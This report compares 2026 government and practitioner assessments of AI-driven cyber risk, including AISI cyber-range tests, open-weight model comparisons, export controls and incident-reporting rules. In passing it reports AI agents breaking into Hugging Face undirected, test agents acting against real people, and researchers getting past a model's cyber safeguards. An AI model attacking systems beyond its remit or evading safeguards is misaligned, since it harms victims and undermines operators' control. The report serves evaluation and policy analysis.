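| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI increases the number and impact of intrusions |
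| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI helps attackers exploit known flaws |

Analysts avoid exact percentages because most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. The scale keeps their wording consistent, but it can still mislead readers who don't look it up. On this scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in three or four, but a busy security chief could take it to mean a risk they can ignore. The 33 percent median for losing control of AI in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey would count as "unlikely".

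The scale is least useful for catastrophes, because any probability up to 5 percent counts as a "remote chance". An incident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 gets the same label as one with a probability of 1 in 100.

The NCSC judged that if defences lagged or stayed the same, there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It reasoned that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to look for flaws and write exploits. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Skilled groups that could adapt AI models or build their own were highly likely to get better at finding flaws nobody else knew about. AI would also help defenders, but a large proportion of systems would not keep pace.

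The last step is conditional on defences lagging. If a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that, the judgement implies a probability of 32 to 40 percent for that route, which is lower than the wording first suggests. The conclusion is also oddly cautious, because if attackers almost certainly improve while defences stand still, critical systems would seem to have at least an even chance of becoming more vulnerable. The NCSC may have meant a serious increase in vulnerability, but it did not define one.

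British analysts can also attach a confidence rating (high, moderate or low), based on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. The published AI assessment doesn't include these ratings, so readers can't tell whether a judgement rests on several good intelligence reports or on a few academic papers.

### "Not years, it is months"

By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had shown how quickly AI could find flaws. Radio Royal quoted a speaker, apparently NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, as saying that new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities, and that AI was not currently a national security threat.

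On 22 June, Horne and the heads of five cyber security agencies from Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) signed a much more urgent statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

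The statement does not specify what would happen within those months, how likely it was or what evidence supported it. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the restricted frontier models would become broadly available within the year, and noted that the agencies did not specifically cite secret or classified sources. The agencies may well have had such sources, but outsiders cannot check the claim against evidence they have not seen.

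The change since 2025 is also smaller than it looks. The NCSC's earlier assessment ran to 2027, which was only months away by June 2026. The agencies recommended exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents, and they acknowledged that none of this was new. The urgency and the audience had changed. The agencies addressed boards and executives and told them to give security chiefs more authority and money. That recommendation would help the hospital's CISO more than another forecast would.

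### How the UK institute measures hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced some of the evidence missing from the Five Eyes statement. One of its measures is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Testers set self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and estimate how long a human expert would need for each. They use the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

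AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference compounds quickly:

Horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/doubling time)

A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI says the curve describes past results and warns against treating it as a forecast.

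The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so a single unusual model did not create the trend. But the estimate has several weaknesses. Experts were timed on only a little over a third of the tasks. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, which put it at the edge of what the test could measure. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

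The institute's other method is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must take over. An early range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route that its designers planted for the model to find. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, so AISI built harder ranges.

The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two of OpenAI's models had beaten it without human help:

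| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

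Twelve successes in a row make it very unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is below about 78 percent. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts were against the same one. The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder well within 15 hours.

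Even so, the result weakens Rob T. Lee's argument that computing costs would restrain a botnet run by AI agents. Those costs are now a much weaker restraint than they appeared to be in September. Taking over 100,000 company networks one at a time would have cost at least $420 million at Mythos's prices. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, it would cost about $17 million. Active defenders would raise that figure, perhaps greatly, and OpenAI could still close the attacker's account.

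The result also bears on the NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely and that skilled people would have to stay involved. It comes from a simulated network rather than a real attack, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them. Whether that attack was "advanced" is debatable, because exposed credentials helped the agents get in. Even if it was, one such event would not prove the judgement wrong, since about three in ten of the events that a well-calibrated analyst calls unlikely should happen.

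The NCSC released *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, on the website of a British security company, reports that the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. That would seem to include the NCSC's own assessment from May 2025.

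Zero Energy gives the hospital's analysts a good reason to revisit their estimate that a ransomware attempt has a 25 percent chance of success. But raising the estimate to 100 percent, the success rate in the test, would ignore the hospital's monitoring, the safeguards on public models and the possibility that most attackers use less capable tools. The test also doesn't help them estimate the other half of their calculation, the chance that someone attacks the hospital in the first place.

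### How the US centre compares models

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because of a September order for federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order.

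CAISI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, using a method inspired by the statistics of school exams, which estimates ability and the difficulty of each question together. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

New odds = old odds × 10^(difference in points/400)

If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91 percent chance, or odds of ten to one. On a harder task that the first model solves 10 percent of the time, the second would succeed about 53 percent of the time.

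In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of June for cyber tasks, and with the strongest American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
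|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the attacker's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is a better guide to its ability. Still, three months after the first model of any kind had completed the range, a model meant for anyone to download had done so too, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. This is some of the best public support for the Five Eyes agencies' timeframe of "months".

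Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. If the lag stays between four and ten months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will appear between January and July 2027. But the lag could easily grow. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps, and in the joint evaluation Kimi K3 performed well below the latest frontier models.

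Kimi K3's overall score is less certain than the other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone. NIST has since listed work on a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, so the July figures do not cover the latest open-weight models.

Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, raised a more basic problem with CAISI's plans to test companies' models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wrote that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them" and that the centre should publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. The Kimi K3 evaluation partly does this. It names the tests and describes how The Last Ones differs from a real network, but it does not specify which attackers would use such a model or how much harm they could do.

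### A review of the research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews existing evidence on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel.

They concluded that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI for cyberattacks, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. They also concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for the worst loss-of-control scenarios but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They reported that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are.

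The report describes that disagreement and the gaps in the evidence without averaging the experts' views into one number. This avoids a weakness of the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, whose median fell between two clusters of opinion. But it gives a government less to act on, because a minister who reads that experts disagree still has to decide how much to spend. Reviews of published research are also slow. This one appeared two months before Mythos Preview and five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its conclusions could not reflect either.

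### Governments and practitioners compared

Government assessments differ from one another as much as they differ from practitioners' work:

| Assessment | What outsiders can check | Period | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2025 | The reasoning, but not the intelligence | To 2027 | Probability words |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Almost nothing | "Months" | A warning |
| AISI, Zero Energy | The test design and results | At the time of testing | Success rates, hours and dollars |
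| International AI Safety Report | The published research it cites | Mostly the present | Findings and disagreements |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey | The questions and combined answers | Up to 50 years | Percentages |
| Murray and colleagues' loss models | The formula and estimates | One year | Dollar ranges |

Secret evidence could give the agencies an advantage, because an analyst who relies on public cases will probably underestimate states, as RAND's interviews suggested. But the agencies hurt their own credibility when they publish a conclusion without its evidence. The Five Eyes statement gives even less detail than Anthropic's much-criticised 2025 report on a Chinese hacking campaign.

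Access to models is a clearer advantage. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release and without its cyber safeguards, which few practitioners outside the AI companies could do. Such access carries risks, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. It resumed most testing only around 1 October. Access also depends on companies' cooperation, which gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with them. However, AISI has less to gain commercially from an alarming result than a security vendor does.

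Governments readily give numbers for things they have measured but rarely for anything else. AISI reports the cost of a simulated break-in to the dollar, but none of these government assessments gives a probability for mass deaths or a billion-dollar incident, even though the NCSC has a scale for expressing one. SaferAI's team, by contrast, published its loss estimates despite their very wide range.

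### Where the security agencies take sides

The NCSC and its foreign counterparts employ many security practitioners, and their advice resembles the profession's. They recommend defence in depth, well-rehearsed responses and the basic maintenance that many organisations neglect. The Five Eyes agencies also told leaders that controls must work during a real incident. The Cloud Security Alliance demanded almost the same thing in its plan for auditable controls.

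In October, three US agencies adopted the approach Lee had called for a month earlier. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agencies approach such incidents through evidence, containment and recovery, building on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance.

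The agencies are closer to the AI companies' view of how fast the technology is moving. The Five Eyes statement predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical". Marcus Hutchins argued in September that AI was not making attackers dramatically faster. By December the NCSC was describing "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

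These positions are compatible, because the agencies agree with the companies about what models can do and with practitioners about how to respond. The agencies have not endorsed the larger claims. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, dismissed the idea of agents taking over the internet, and neither the NCSC's 2025 assessment nor the Five Eyes statement contradicts him. In 2025 the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, which is close to Hutchins's view.

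The agencies' advice to patch faster is sound whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so they can give it without estimating that chance. It is harder to decide whether a model is safe enough to release without such an estimate. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, so its results can be used to judge what the models are able to do, but not the risk to the public once the safeguards are on. OpenAI's own leadership judged that risk for GPT-6 Astra.

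## How the findings reach security guidance and law

An assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Security practitioners can turn their findings into guidance for colleagues, appeal to the public, or try to influence governments. A rule that follows a report may have had other causes, so timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a rule that cites a finding, adopts its terms, or changes after practitioners object.

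### From the April briefing to the summits

The Cloud Security Alliance followed its April briefing on Claude Mythos Preview with three "AI Storm Summits", held in San Francisco in May and in New York and Washington in June. Hundreds of people attended, from large banks, small schools, healthcare and several levels of government. The alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026) reported the discussions in July. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The report is based on handwritten notes, which the alliance's chief analyst, Rich Mogull, acknowledges have gaps. For these reasons, the report describes what "several organizations" do without naming or counting them.

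Participants agreed that the hard part was now checking and fixing flaws, which took longer than finding them. They also thought the profession's shared lists were failing. The standard severity score doesn't reflect whether an attacker could reach a flaw on a particular network, such as a hospital's. NIST, which adds details such as severity scores to the public catalogue of flaws, processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before. It now fully processes only flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in certain software important to the government.

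Many participants said expert-level flaw-hunting doesn't require a model like Mythos, because older and open-weight models could do it with a good "harness", meaning the software, instructions and checks around the model. If they are right, restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped. These participants wanted to share harness designs but worried that attackers would study them. Lee similarly worries that someone could use a model to develop a countermeasure to a published detection method overnight.

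The summits did not settle which decisions a person must approve, or who is accountable when an agent causes harm. In New York, participants discussed exercises in which an organisation disconnects from its AI supplier and tries to keep working. That month, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two best models without notice.

In August the Cloud Security Alliance opened an online resource centre for this research. The alliance's *Frontier Ready Cybersecurity* offers local chapters a starter kit with ten templates for running their own summits. Facilitators first take a course called "Understanding Mythos", and the alliance uses anonymised notes from each summit in its research. Local summits could reach organisations that would never send anyone to San Francisco. But the process is partly circular, because facilitators trained on the alliance's view lead the discussions that it then uses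 as evidence for that view.

Some of the alliance's bulletins are also written with AI assistance, which is another reason to check their figures against the original source. Even accurate figures can mislead. The initiative's page contrasts 271 fixes in Firefox with only three credited catalogue entries, but software makers sometimes group many fixes under one entry, so the gap doesn't show that 268 flaws are missing from the catalogue.

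### An operating model for too many flaws

The April briefing told organisations to set up permanent "vulnerability operations" teams. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The VulnOps Operating Model* describes how such a team would work. The team would handle flaws in the organisation's own code and running systems, as well as patches from suppliers, in one continuous process instead of through quarterly tests and monthly patching.

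The team would first merge duplicate reports, then ask for up to four kinds of evidence, depending on how important the system is:

1. An attacker can reach the flawed code.
2. Certain inputs make the software misbehave.
3. An exploit works in an isolated copy.
4. An attack would get past the organisation's other defences.

A hospital could give low priority to a severe flaw in code that no outsider can reach. It could pre-approve routine patches for office computers but require a person to approve changes to the admissions system. If it can't patch an old scanner, it could isolate the machine, name someone responsible and set a date to review the decision. The paper makes the vulnerability team accountable for emergency patches, and business or legal leaders accountable for leaving a flaw unfixed. This partly answers Marcus Hutchins's complaint that the people who see a threat often have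 no authority to act.

The paper's main measure is the absorption rate:

Absorption rate = findings resolved in 30 days / findings created in 30 days

Suppose the hospital confirms 60 new findings in a month and resolves 45. Its rate is 0.75, and the backlog grows by 15. If it searched less thoroughly and confirmed only 40, the same 45 fixes would give a rate of 1.13, although the hospital would be no safer. Because of this problem, the paper requires teams to report the raw numbers, as well as the share of fixes that break something and the share of flaws that return.

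A good rate can also hide a large backlog. Research from 2019 found that the typical organisation fixed about one in ten of its open flaws each month. A hospital that fixed flaws at that rate and received 60 new findings a month would eventually have a steady backlog of 600. It would then resolve 60 findings a month and score 1.0 despite the backlog. The age of the oldest critical findings, which the paper also recommends reporting, may therefore be more informative to a board than the headline rate.

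### Did organisations change what they do?

Some summit participants said they had moved from quarterly tests to systems that find, check and fix the most urgent flaws within hours. Several said they now pass a flaw to engineers only after confirming that an attacker could exploit it. The initiative's page describes one company that scanned 12 percent of its systems in six weeks and found more than 4,500 problems, over 1,400 of them of critical or high severity. At that rate, a full scan would find about 37,500. These accounts suggest that some organisations are searching harder, but don't show how many problems they fixed or whether the briefing prompted the change.

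The best available figures predate the briefing. The alliance cites a report that found organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024, while the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Figures for 2026 will give a first indication of whether practice improved, though a rise in the number of patches could hide real progress.

The security vendor Qualys published *Handling the Vulnerability Surge in the Post-Mythos Era* (2026) less than three weeks after the briefing. The paper matched each stage of finding and fixing flaws to a Qualys product. The Cloud Security Alliance says Qualys then collaborated on the alliance's operating model. In August the CSAI Foundation (2026), the alliance's AI arm, welcomed Qualys, Rubrik and Zscaler as members. The operating model is still useful to an organisation that buys nothing, because giving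 someone clear authority to order a patch costs little. But companies that sell continuous scanning benefit when the profession decides that scanning must be continuous.

### The August open letter

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, more than 100 companies signed an open letter on cyber defence, as Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reported. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* contains the text. The signatories warn of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They make requests of four groups:

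| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as an urgent leadership priority and fix the most dangerous weaknesses |
| Security companies | Test defences continuously and help essential services install tools |
| Governments | Fund defence, share intelligence and give hospitals and utilities access to defensive AI |
| AI companies | Pay for support and training, make agents traceable and share monitoring methods |

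Many of the letter's signatories would earn money from the spending they recommend. But the signatories include banks, insurers and General Motors as well as AI and security companies, so the letter is more than a sales pitch. The list OpenAI published contains no hospital or water utility, though the letter names both as at risk.

The letter mostly describes the danger of attackers using AI. It doesn't mention the Hugging Face attack, in which one signatory's agents broke into another signatory's systems. Its requests for traceable agents and better monitoring are relevant to that attack, but it doesn't ask AI companies to stop a test when an alert goes off.

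The letter had about 150 signatories by early September, but TechInformed reported that it set no deadlines, binding requirements or investment amounts. Without a dated promise, outsiders can't tell whether a company did anything because it signed. For instance, OpenAI now gives vetted defenders greater access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, but in June it was already offering its Daybreak tools for finding and patching flaws. Three US agencies issued guidance on runaway agents in October, which fits the letter's call for government action but could equally be a response to the July attack.

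### Early access for the US government

President Trump signed an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget.

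The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures are close to what practitioners wanted. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey worried about small utilities, and summit participants complained that the existing system for handling flaws was overloaded.

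The institute published its survey in September and the alliance published its summit report in July, both too late to influence the order. The April briefing came before the order, and its contributors included former senior cyber officials. But the order cites no assessment, and nothing in its text shows that the briefing shaped it. Anthropic's announcement alone could have prompted the order.

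The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps. The order does not define "covered frontier model", developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Collecting details of models and unpatched flaws in federal systems would also give attackers a valuable target.

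### Eighteen days of export controls

The order stated that its provisions on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence. Anthropic needed one to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

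Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply with the directive, the company had to disable both models for every customer. The government's letter did not specify the security concern, and the government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted.

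Enterprise AI World reports that the government acted after it learned of a study in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Practitioners disagreed with the government about what the finding meant. Anthropic had privately shown the study to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who wrote that the researchers had asked models to review code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Defenders do this every day. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws.

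More than 100 security leaders and experts then asked the government to lift the directive, SC Media reported. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop, which noted that the directive did not cover OpenAI's similar tools. Their argument was reasonable, since restricting one company does little if attackers can use another company's model. But it is hard to reconcile with the April briefing, in which practitioners had treated Mythos Preview as a turning point, unless rivals had largely caught up by June or the briefing put too much weight on one model.

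The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The documented change was that Anthropic trained a new classifier, software that detects and blocks the behaviour described in the study. The experts' letter may also have added pressure. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It also admitted that the new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, which partly supports Moussouris's prediction. DW also reported a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

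The episode put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary framework. A developer that has seen a rival lose access to its best models for 18 days has a strong reason to accept an early government test, whatever the order says about licensing.

### Duties in California and the European Union

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September, so the assessments made in 2026 did not shape either one.

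SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. That duty matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model OpenAI did not plan to release. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

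The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show it meets its duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must assess these risks before release, define an acceptable level of risk and generally involve independent evaluators.

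The two sets of rules differ most in how they handle incidents:

| Event | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident | 2 days |
| Theft of model weights | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | 5 days |
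| Serious cyberattack involving a model | 15 days, if it meets the same definition | 5 days |

The Hugging Face attack might not have been reportable in California. Nobody was hurt, so it would probably have had to qualify as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had five days to report the attack after learning of its agents' role, around 19 July. The company would not have been penalised under either deadline for misjudging the alert on 27 June, because both limit how long a company can take to report an incident once it has recognised it.

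Practitioners' work clearly influenced the drafting of the EU code. A draft from March 2025 asked companies to secure model weights to SL3, a level defined in RAND's study, or an equivalent. The final code doesn't require SL3 and instead lets each company define which attackers it will defend against, though these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state.

SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the Cloud Security Alliance's annex becomes one of those practices, companies will have to address it without California passing a new law. They could still describe a weak version of the annex, since the law mainly requires them to publish a framework and follow it.

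### Questions for OpenAI and a proposed kill switch

A House subcommittee and state attorneys general have also sent requests to OpenAI. These requests create no new duties, but officials can use them to ask about matters that the company's invited investigators were not allowed to examine, such as why staff let the June test continue. If the answers become public, they could help practitioners as much as lawmakers.

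The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has the same central idea as the kill-switch controls planned for the alliance's annex. An emergency stop is an obvious response to a runaway system, so the similarity is not evidence that one influenced the other. Practitioners could contribute more to the details, such as a legal requirement for timed drills as well as a switch.

### Guidance that ages within months

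The alliance's own figures show how fast its advice can become outdated. Microsoft fixed about 200 flaws in its June 2026 monthly update, a record at the time. It fixed 570 in July and 974 in September, so a hospital that planned its staffing around June's record would have prepared for about a fifth of September's flaws. Microsoft attributed both the July increase and the September record to its own use of AI.

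Those numbers probably overstate the extra work, because one update can fix hundreds of flaws. The operating model therefore counts an update as a single finding. That rule and a rule about who can order an emergency patch will stay useful longer than any forecast of patch numbers. Laws also become outdated, and legislators usually take longer to revise them than a security team would.

### Who briefs the senators

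On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders brought AI risk researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief his colleagues. Hinton had recently called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not unreasonable". After the briefing, he told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year to act.

Lee complained that security and forensics were missing from the room. He wanted senators to see what the Hugging Face investigation had cost before they accepted that agents could hold the internet to ransom. He also partly blamed his own profession, saying that each side struggles to explain what the other does.

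His complaint is fair, but the senators did hear from Cotra, who knew the evidence from helping investigate the attack for METR. The panel lacked someone who had restored a hospital's systems after an attack and could tell senators how long a rural hospital with one IT employee would take to install an urgent patch.
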